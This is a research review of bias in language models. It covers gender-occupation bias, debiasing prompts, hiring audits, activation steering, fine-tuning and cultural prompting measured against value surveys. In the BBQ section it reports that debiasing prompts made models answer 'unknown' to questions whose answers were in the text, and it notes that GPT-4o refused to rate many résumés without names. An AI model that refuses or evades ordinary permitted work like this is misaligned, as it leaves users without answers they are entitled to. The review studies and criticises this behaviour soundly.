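If a model picked the carpenter in 80 per cent of sentences with a male pronoun and 30 per cent of those with a female one, the selection bias for carpenters would be 50 percentage points. A negative number means the model associates the occupation with women. The average bias ignores the signs, so male and female stereotypes do not cancel out.

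Sivakumar and colleagues measured selection bias first by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the two occupations as continuations of the text, and then with a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for every model, so the occupations with the strongest bias before prompting usually had the strongest bias afterwards.

A correlation measures the pattern of the biases rather than their size. If a prompt exactly halved the selection bias of every occupation, the correlation would be 1. Llama 3 70B came fairly close to this. Its average bias fell from 21.96 to 9.88 per cent, with a correlation of 0.94. The table shows the average bias of three of the models, in per cent, for the two kinds of sentence:

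| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 | 48.7 | 27.7 | 7.3 |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7 | 45.4 | 19.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4 | 17.1 | 5.6 | 2.7 |

Llama 3 8B and Falcon became less biased only on sentences with one possible answer. The prompt seems to have helped them interpret those sentences correctly without weakening the stereotype they use when a sentence is ambiguous. Only Llama 3 70B became much less biased on both ambiguous and unambiguous sentences.

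The pattern is less stable for some other traits. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions about people, the lower limit of the correlation was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

### Prompts against stereotypes

The multiple-choice prompt did not mention fairness. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, with these results for Llama 3 8B:

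| Prompt | Average bias (%) | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-correction by explaining | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Self-correction by answering again | 29.6 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotype with "all" | 18.1 | −0.62 |
| Reversed stereotype with "most" | 9.3 | −0.47 |

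The fairness instruction reduced bias slightly, and asking the model to correct itself increased it a little. Adding a reversed stereotype, such as "Most flutists are men, and most drummers are women", reduced the average bias considerably, but the negative correlation means that many occupations now leaned the other way. Using "all" instead of "most" also lowered accuracy from 98 to 80 per cent on clear sentences that fit the usual stereotype, so the model sometimes followed the statement instead of the sentence. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect, so the reduction in bias did not come from simply adding text.

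The placeholder method worked best with this model. It changed the pattern much less in the other three, where the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. Worked examples also changed the pattern little. When Llama 3 8B was given 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, concentrated on the most biased occupations, its average bias fell to 15.1 per cent, but the correlation remained at least 0.90.

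Self-correction can work better with more guidance. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. They compared several ways of applying these methods with eleven other debiasing methods, on three models and five bias benchmarks. The two best approaches both used guided self-revision, one by itself and the other combined with fine-tuning. The average bias was as low as 2 per cent, with 90 per cent accuracy on reasoning tests. Those tests might not show whether the model had become reluctant to answer questions about people, a side effect that other debiasing prompts have had.

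### Fewer answers instead of fairer ones

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found this side effect using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. A BBQ question might describe an older and a younger colleague setting up a printer and ask which of them had trouble. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is "unknown". Another version of the question adds this information, and the model should then name the colleague who had trouble.

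One debiasing method adds a short phrase to the prompt, meant to make the model use what it knows about bias. With the phrase, Mistral-7B correctly answered "unknown" to 90 per cent of questions whose answer was not in the text, up from 36 per cent. But it also answered "unknown" to 77 per cent of questions whose answer was in the text, up from 13 per cent, and its correct answers to these questions fell from 77 to 17 per cent. GPT-3.5 answered "unknown" to 44 per cent of these answerable questions, up from 7 per cent. The phrase made both models more cautious whether or not caution was appropriate.

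The usual bias score for answerable questions hides this:

bias score = 2 × biased answers / (all answers except "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 10 of 100 questions and gives the stereotypical answer to 47 of the other 90. Its bias score is about 4 per cent. If a debiasing prompt raises the number of "unknown" answers to 80, and 10 of the other 20 are stereotypical, the score falls to zero. That suggests no bias, although the model has declined to answer most of the questions. Mistral's bias score on answerable questions improved from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent, while its accuracy collapsed.

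These models are old, and newer ones may be better at recognising when a text contains the answer. The problem with the score remains, so a bias test should also report how many answerable questions the model gets right.

### The same application with a different name

In hiring audits, researchers give a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If one group of names consistently gets better results, the names must be the reason. But the effect may not come from race or gender alone, since a name can also suggest age or social class.

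Auditors also have to check how often decisions change by chance. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that rate the work of call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.41 per cent of its judgements when identity details were changed, but only 1.33 per cent when given the same input again. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88 per cent with new identity details and 9.00 per cent with the same input, so most of its changes would probably have happened anyway.

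An audit cannot establish what in a model's training caused a bias. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, could only suggest possible causes for the biases they found in Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The people who rated answers during training may have had different views from the average American voter, or the model may have overgeneralised from training meant to counteract racism and sexism.

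An audit of Claude 2.0 covered 70 kinds of decision, from mortgages to work visas. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" between a given group and a 60-year-old white man. Simple instructions worked well. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to decide as if it had not seen the demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15. If the white man's chance of a "yes" is 50 per cent, a score of 0.15 means the other applicant's chance is about 54 per cent.

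The new decisions correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the instructions did not make the model decide at random. However, the correlation would not reveal whether the model had become more or less generous to everyone equally.

### Accepting everyone or no one

Similar instructions had exactly this effect in two small models. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B invented applications for university places and jobs, with names that suggested the applicant's race. The table shows acceptance rates in per cent without a fairness instruction:

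| Model and task | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Gemma, hiring | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama, admissions | 56.0 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama, hiring | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 50.0 |

To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan took the standard deviation of a model's decisions on four equally qualified applicants, one from each group. They averaged this over many profiles to get a score from 0 to 50. Gemma scored 13.5 for admissions. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised the score to 19.6 and cut the acceptance rate by 25 percentage points. Adding that discrimination is "illegal and unethical" raised the score further, to 23.1.

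Gemma rejected every applicant when given another instruction, that affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision, which gave it a perfect bias score of 0. When told it was very important that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, Gemma rejected almost every applicant for admission and every applicant for a job. The same sentence made Llama accept every applicant for admission and nearly every applicant for a job.

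Nguyen and Tan chose their original prompts because the models showed bias with them. With other prompts, the models showed no bias, accepted everyone or rejected everyone. Models this sensitive might have reacted just as strongly to any added sentence, and the comparison did not include an irrelevant statement, as the pronoun test did. The results therefore show that small changes to a prompt can strongly affect small models, but not that the request for fairness itself caused the models' reaction.

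### Adding the details of a real job

Larger models can also become biased when the task changes, even with the same fairness instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a simple hiring test, the remaining racial gaps were close to zero, which agrees with Tamkin and colleagues' result.

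The researchers then added the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture from its careers page. Given details about Meta, the three commercial models invited Black applicants to interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

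When the commercial models had to reason before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

All of these prompts contained an anti-bias instruction, so the study shows how much bias remained but not how much the instruction removed. It also shows that a fairness prompt that works in a simple test may fail in the actual job.

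### Whether newer models respond better

The direction of hiring bias has changed between generations of models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models without telling them to be fair. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured applicants with typically white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured these applicants, and nine favoured applicants with typically Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap. This suggests that changes in training can reduce bias without a fairness instruction. However, the applications were short profiles, and Karvonen and Marks found that gaps can appear when a prompt contains more detail.

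Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness instruction on fairly recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They used 60 Japanese résumés with male and female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a female name. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender did not meaningfully reduce this gap overall. The standardised effect fell by about a quarter in GPT-4o and by about half in DeepSeek-V3, but it rose in Llama 3.3 70B.

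Removing the name from the prompt eliminated nearly all of the difference. This also changes the prompt, but it withholds the information instead of asking the model to ignore it. It also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42 per cent of the résumés without names. Other details can still reveal an applicant's background. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges even when the résumés contained no names.

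Asking the model for reasons does not reliably reduce bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effect varied between models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither a request for reasons nor a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced bias.

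A weak instruction may even make stronger models more biased. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) measured how often a model changed its recommendation when the prestige of papers' authors changed. A mild warning against relying on authority raised this rate by 3.9 percentage points overall for three leading commercial models. A strong instruction to judge content first reduced the rate for all eight models tested, but the average was still 31.4 per cent. This test concerned prestige rather than race or gender, so the results may not apply to social bias.

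Newer models are not always less biased in open-ended writing. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each, then measured how strongly names, genders, ethnicities and sexual orientations were associated with particular jobs, interests, levels of education and social classes. Higher scores mean stronger associations, and GPT-5 averaged 0.95, compared with 0.68 for the older GPT-4o.

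The researchers then asked for diverse profiles and added "Avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral and inclusive". None of the 16 kinds of association became significantly weaker. This comparison appears to include only six models, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The instruction may also have targeted the wrong thing, because a list of 20 people can include every ethnic group and still give each group its own typical occupation. Asking the model to assign occupations independently of ethnicity would be a more direct test.

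There is little sign that newer models respond better to fairness instructions, although some have smaller biases to begin with. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Changing internal signals or weights

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models' internal signals, a form of activation steering. As with DiffMean, they took the difference between an open model's average signals for two groups, here from simple texts about people of different races and genders. This gives a direction u, scaled to length 1. While the model evaluated an application, they replaced each signal v by

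v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Every applicant then has the same position between, for instance, "male" and "female", while the rest of the signal stays the same.

This method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every realistic test, and usually to less than 1 point. It also worked when applicants' colleges suggested their race. Most models' performance fell only slightly, although Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use this method.

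Edits to a model's internal signals can fail too. Nguyen and Tan replaced the signals that represented race with their average, which cut Gemma's bias by 57 per cent in admissions and 38 per cent in hiring. When they used the admissions edit on applications written as bulleted lists, Gemma rejected almost everyone. A similar edit reversed the bias in Llama's hiring decisions. The acceptance rate fell from 83 to 20 per cent for Asian applicants and rose from 50 to 85 per cent for white applicants.

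Changing the weights does not guarantee fairness either. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B before and after instruction tuning. Average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 per cent in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 per cent in Falcon, but the correlation across occupations between bias before and after tuning was at least 0.98. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore left the pattern of bias about as intact as prompting did.

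*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in answer quality between demographic groups. The program that scored the answers gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, which may be one reason the differences widened.

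Researchers trained models on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. The model answered both prompts, and a program changed the demographic words in one answer so that both referred to the same person. A scoring program then rated both answers under the same prompt, and training penalised any difference between their average scores. This reduced the differences between groups while preserving the overall quality of the answers.

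Demir and colleagues applied this penalty only where race or gender should not affect the answer, and the models still used these details where they mattered. A blanket instruction to ignore gender does not make that distinction, so it could lead to bad advice on a medical question where the right answer differs between men and women.

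## Value surveys answered by models told to speak for a country

Cultural prompting tells a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture. It is meant to correct models' tendency to express the values of rich Western countries by default. Researchers can compare the answers with international surveys that have asked people in more than a hundred countries about religion, family, authority and trust. In most tests, naming a country brings the model's answers closer to that country's survey results, but it can also move them further away, sometimes for countries that the default answers already matched.

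### A map with two axes

Much of the later work builds on *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which tested a series of OpenAI models on ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys. These surveys combine the World Values Survey with a European counterpart. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two sets of priorities. The researchers excluded five countries with missing data, leaving human answers from 107 countries and territories.

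The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the same ten questions to map the world's values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. People near the secular end attach less importance to religion, authority and the traditional family.

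To place a set of answers on the map, one first standardises each answer by subtracting the average human answer to that question and dividing by the standard deviation. Write z₁, … z₁₀ for the results. The coordinates are

x = 1.81 × Σₖ aₖzₖ + 0.38

y = 1.61 × Σₖ bₖzₖ − 0.01

The weights aₖ and bₖ come from principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation between respondents. A country's position is the average position of its people, and the distance between a model and a country c is the length of the straight line between them:

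d = √((x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)²)

The two axes capture only 39 per cent of the variation in the human answers, and errors on different questions can cancel out. A model can therefore match a country's position while giving rather different answers from people there.

Tao and colleagues first told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey question. For cultural prompting, they added that this person was born and lived in a particular country. They used ten wordings of the description, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

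Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. Naming the country reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o and from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4. The distance fell less for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 3.35 to 2.83. Naming the country did not help or made the match worse for 19 to 29 per cent of countries, depending on the model.

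### How a prompt can overshoot

An example with invented coordinates shows how the average can improve while some countries lose. Suppose a model's default position is (2, 1), and compare a distant country A with a nearby country B:

| Country | Position of its people | Distance from default | Position of prompted model | Distance with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −3) | 5.0 | (−0.7, −2.6) | 0.5 |
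| B | (2.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | (3.5, 3.0) | 2.0 |

For country A, the prompt moves the model's answers almost all the way to those of the country's survey respondents. For country B, it moves them in the right direction but five times as far as it should, as if the model had exaggerated what makes B distinctive. The average distance between the model's answers and the respondents' still falls from 2.75 to 1.25.

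With cultural prompting, the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while the distance to Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's answers for Finland must have moved by at least 2.23, but the distances do not show in which direction. Distances rose similarly for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, which were also close to the model's default answers. Taiwan's distance rose too, from 2.40 to 3.94, although it was not close to the default.

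When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o gave a single set of answers, and these were closest to Finland's. Some country had to be nearest, so the match does not show that the model represents Finnish values accurately. Only its answers when told to speak for Finland test what it associates with the country, and their error was larger than the average for all countries.

Some of the error may come from the format of the test. Suppose 65 per cent of a country's people think that most people can be trusted. The country's average lies between the two answers, but a model that speaks for the average person will probably pick the majority answer every time. The model is then scored like a country where everybody agrees. If this happens on several questions, its position will be more extreme than the country's, even though it identified the majority view on each.

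### Newer models and optimised prompts

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on six countries. They used a different survey, designed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions give six scores for qualities such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They measured distance by adding up the differences on all six scores.

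Seven of the eight models moved closer to the six countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792 points, but Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries. The United States was the closest country before and after prompting. Across all models, the distance fell by 13 per cent for the United States, 17 per cent for China, 19 per cent for Japan and 22 per cent for India. It rose by 4 per cent for Iran and 14 per cent for France.

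When told to answer for France, every model gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French. One likely reason is that the models gave similar answers for all the Western democracies, for instance on whether an employee may break a company rule in the company's interest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers the most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think they changed them too much.

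However, Hofstede's scores are very sensitive to changes in the answers to individual questions. Each score comes from four questions, and if the average answer to one of them moves by one step on its five-point scale, the score changes by 25 to 40 points. The models' average error for France was about 31 points per score, which a difference of roughly one step on one question could produce.

A better prompt might correct some of these errors. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test with five open models and then ran prompt optimisers that tried to minimise the distance on the map. They tuned the prompt on four fifths of the countries and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average distance with no country, with a simple hand-written sentence and with the most successful optimiser:

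| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| "You are a citizen of" the country | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Optimised | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

The hand-written sentence helped every model, and the optimiser improved on it for four of the five. For the fifth, Llama 3.3, none of the four optimiser set-ups that Eren and colleagues tried did as well. The most successful set-up used a large model to suggest new instructions. When a model with 1 billion weights suggested them instead, the optimised prompt was sometimes worse than the hand-written one.

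The gains varied widely between countries. With the optimised prompt, GPT-OSS 120B came 4.29 closer to Jordan than it did with no country in the prompt, but only 0.14 closer to the United States. Gains were large for many African-Islamic, South Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries and small for several Western ones, and some countries remained badly matched.

Testing on new countries prevents the optimiser from memorising each country's position, but the prompt can still contain general information about the right answers. All five models leaned towards self-expression by default, so an instruction that pushed every answer the other way would improve the answers for most countries. The results do not distinguish such a correction from better use of what the model knows about each country.

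### Role-play, forecasts and local languages

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared several ways of mentioning a country. They asked four models, somewhat older than the leading ones of late 2026, 101 questions from the World Values Survey. The 13 language-country pairs included Arabic for Jordan, Spanish for Mexico and Hindi for India.

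The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of the human respondents, compared with asking the same question in English without naming a country. Closeness is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the table means the answers moved further away. All four prompts were in the local language.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
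|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from" the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| How would someone from the country answer? | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked better than role-play for three of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which did better with it in all 13 combinations. For Claude, the wording made almost no difference. Gemini's figures cover fewer questions because it gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the forecasting prompts.

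These gains were small compared with the distances that remained. GPT-5.4's forecasts reduced its average distance from 0.343 to 0.270. Even an ideal answer would leave some distance, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the whole spread of human answers. If 62 per cent of people say yes and 38 per cent say no, a model that answers yes is still 0.38 away. Without knowing the lowest possible distance for these questions, we cannot tell how much of the remaining 0.270 is due to error.

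Prompting helped least for Britain, Canada and the United States. It brought GPT-5.4's forecasts only 0.010 to 0.025 closer to those countries' answers and moved Qwen's further from all three. This is compatible with Luther and Brown's finding that the United States is the country closest to the default answers, since a default that already fits a country leaves little room for improvement. The models also seem to handle large, well-known contrasts better than small differences between similar countries. GPT-5.4 improved most on religion, while questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult for all the models.

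Writing the prompt in the local language had little effect by itself, and for Qwen it made the match worse. Other studies find a modest benefit. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a study of 64 countries by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, in which matching the prompt's language to the country helped somewhat but did not remove the advantage of Western countries.

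The effect also depends on the model's training. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) had four models answer World Values Survey questions as individual participants from Egypt and the United States. Each prompt gave the participant's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. GPT-3.5's similarity to the Egyptian participants rose from 47.1 out of 100 with English prompts to 50.2 with Arabic prompts. For Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English text, the score fell from 48.0 to 44.7.

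The language of a prompt is also a poor indicator of the user's country. A user writing in Arabic could be from Egypt or Morocco, and many people write in English at work without wanting to express American values. Naming the country avoids both problems.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to improve on simple role-play with a method they called anthropological prompting. They told GPT-3.5 to reason, before answering, about things such as how a culture looks from inside and outside, and the person's social position and experiences. Similarity to the Egyptian participants rose from 48.3 to 51.0, and the share of exactly matching answers rose from 24.4 to 28.4 per cent. The gains were larger for people from less privileged backgrounds. The ordinary prompt had no instruction to reason, so this comparison does not show whether the anthropological content or the reasoning helped.

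### Why a gap remains

A prompted model may misrepresent a country because it has learned too little about the culture, because it fails to use what it has learned, or because it reduces the country to a stereotype that leaves out most of the variation among its people. There is evidence for all three problems, and they need different remedies.

The best-documented effect of naming a country in a prompt is that the model uses knowledge it already had but would otherwise leave unused. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan.

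They then tested seven models on questions about names, cities and cultural facts, each with one American and one local answer. When asked in Turkish with no other hint, Gemma 2 9B chose the Turkish answer 56 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. When the prompt said that the user lived in Turkey, this rose to 91 per cent. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of this gap.

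This test makes the knowledge easy to use, because someone who reads "Turkey" can often rule out the American option without knowing much about Turkish life. It also covers facts rather than values, but Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar pattern for values. GPT-5.4 came closer to the human answers when forecasting them than when playing a role, so the role-play prompt left some of its knowledge unused. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who similarly found that models that could describe a group's distribution of opinions often failed to reproduce it when answering as its members.

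A lack of knowledge is harder to establish. GPT-5.4's forecasts greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. The model may never have learned these facts, or it may have failed to recall them. A test like Calderon and colleagues', which checks whether a model can complete a passage from its likely training text, could help distinguish the two. Because the survey results are public, a good forecast may come from remembering published figures rather than from a wider understanding of a country.

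Stereotyping shows up as too little variation. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were very close together, near the middle of almost every scale. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Zhang had six small open models answer as individuals from 14 countries. The human respondents' answers covered an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the models' answers covered 2.1 to 2.7.

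This is compatible with the overshooting in other tests. A model might exaggerate how religious Jordan is compared with Finland and also give the same answer for every Jordanian. A national average can reveal the exaggeration but not the loss of variation within the country.

The loss of variation also affects longer texts. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a sentence naming the country. Naming the country made the stories more alike for all five models tested, and more stereotypical according to a judge model. On a scale where identical texts score 1, average similarity rose from 0.333 to 0.359 for Gemma 2 27B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

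Activation steering, using a vector derived from prompts with and without a country, avoided much of this uniformity in Gemma 2 9B. The steered stories were almost as varied as those written without a country and had more local content. The uniformity is therefore partly an effect of the prompt, since the same weights can produce more varied local stories. But steering was less effective at getting the right answer. The model chose the local name 74 per cent of the time with steering, compared with 91 per cent when the prompt named the country.

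Values can also be hard to change one at a time. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different values are entangled inside the models and calls this a key constraint on cultural alignment. A prompt that makes a model's answers more religious might therefore also change its answers to questions where its default was already close to the country's, much as asking for harder texts also made the texts more formal.

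### How far to trust the surveys

All these comparisons assume that a model's survey answers reflect something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five leading models of the time and 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, yet the average answer often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

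Tao and colleagues' ten wordings changed only the description of the respondent. The order and format of the options stayed the same, so the wordings do not control for the effects of either. Reversing the options could therefore alter a difference between two models or two prompts. A large change, such as the one for Jordan, is much less likely to be caused by the format.

Khan and colleagues also had models judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote 600 cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated them. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, on preferences between short-term and long-term orientation. This is weaker evidence of instability than the effect of reversing the options, since reasoning about a letter can justify a different rating.

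The answer options a model is given can create a preference. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when the model had to favour one of two countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They also measured how well prompts could make the models answer like people from 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt with worked examples reduced the ratio to 1.9. By this measure, the average opinion in another country would be a better guide to a country's views than a model told to speak for it.

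The comparison is somewhat unfair if each country's figure is an average over many people. Averages tend to be moderate and so close to each other, while a model that gives one answer per question will often pick an option near one end of the scale. Asking the models to estimate the country's average would be fairer.

None of these surveys measures what a model writes when a user asks for something other than survey answers. Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict a model's behaviour in everyday use. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* cites the argument that direct questions about values can trigger safety training and hide a model's underlying preferences. In the personality experiments described earlier, prompts changed models' descriptions of themselves much more than their choices, so a model told to be Jordanian might give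 convincing answers about the importance of God and still write a business letter in its usual style. Veselovsky and colleagues came closer to ordinary use with stories, but they measured variety and stereotypes rather than values.

A country is also a crude substitute for a culture. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) addresses this by dividing ten countries into single-culture and multi-culture ones according to their ethnic diversity, but this still leaves out differences of class, religion and generation. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models matched better-educated and higher-status people more closely than others, so a model can match a country's average well while matching its working class poorly.

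Adding demographic details to the prompt also has limits. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier's finding that variables such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. Even a model that perfectly captured the link between these traits and opinions could not predict most individual answers from them.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

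Fine-tuning can bring a model closer to survey results, but it can also remove much of the variation that prompting leaves. Zhang and colleagues trained their six models on answers from 20 people in each of the 14 countries, then tested them on other respondents. The prompts described each person the same way before and after training, so the comparison shows what fine-tuning added to prompting.

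Similarity to the human answers rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The table shows how variation changed on two measures. The first is the average difference between answers for people from different countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second is the percentage of answers that match the most common human choice.

| Respondents | Difference between countries, before | After | Most common choice, before | After |
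|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5 | 52.3 |
| Humans | 37.9 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Even before training, the models' answers varied less than people's do. After training, the models gave nearly the same answers whichever country the prompt named, and most of them chose the majority answer more often than people did. On a question about trusting people of another nationality, almost all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time, although 54 per cent of human respondents said they trusted such people somewhat.

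This kind of uniformity raises the similarity score. Suppose a question has three unordered options, which 50, 30 and 20 per cent of people choose. A model that chose answers at random in these proportions would match a randomly chosen person 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that always gave the most common answer would match 50 per cent of the time. The second model is less realistic but scores higher, and the same is true in prompting studies that compare answers person by person.

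Zhang and colleagues suspect that training favours simple solutions that use a narrow part of the network. They found that, in most cases, fewer than a tenth of the units that were most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards, but they do not present this as proof of the cause. Another possible explanation is that personal traits predict opinions only weakly, so learning the most common answer is an easy way for a model to reduce its error. Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of fine-tuning, and methods based on preferences or rewards could have different effects.

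Fine-tuning can also move errors from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three open models on 63 descriptions of people from three countries, each combining sex, age group and education. They then fine-tuned the models on the five descriptions with the worst results, using fewer than 1,200 training examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, the measured bias fell by 16.8 per cent, and results improved for all five targeted groups. But the worst results shifted from Americans before the training to elderly Chinese people afterwards.

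AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Arabic and English text. When prompted in Arabic, AceGPT scored 49.5 for similarity to the Egyptian participants, compared with 44.7 for Llama 2. When prompted in English, it scored 54.6 for similarity to the American participants, compared with 63.9 for Llama 2.

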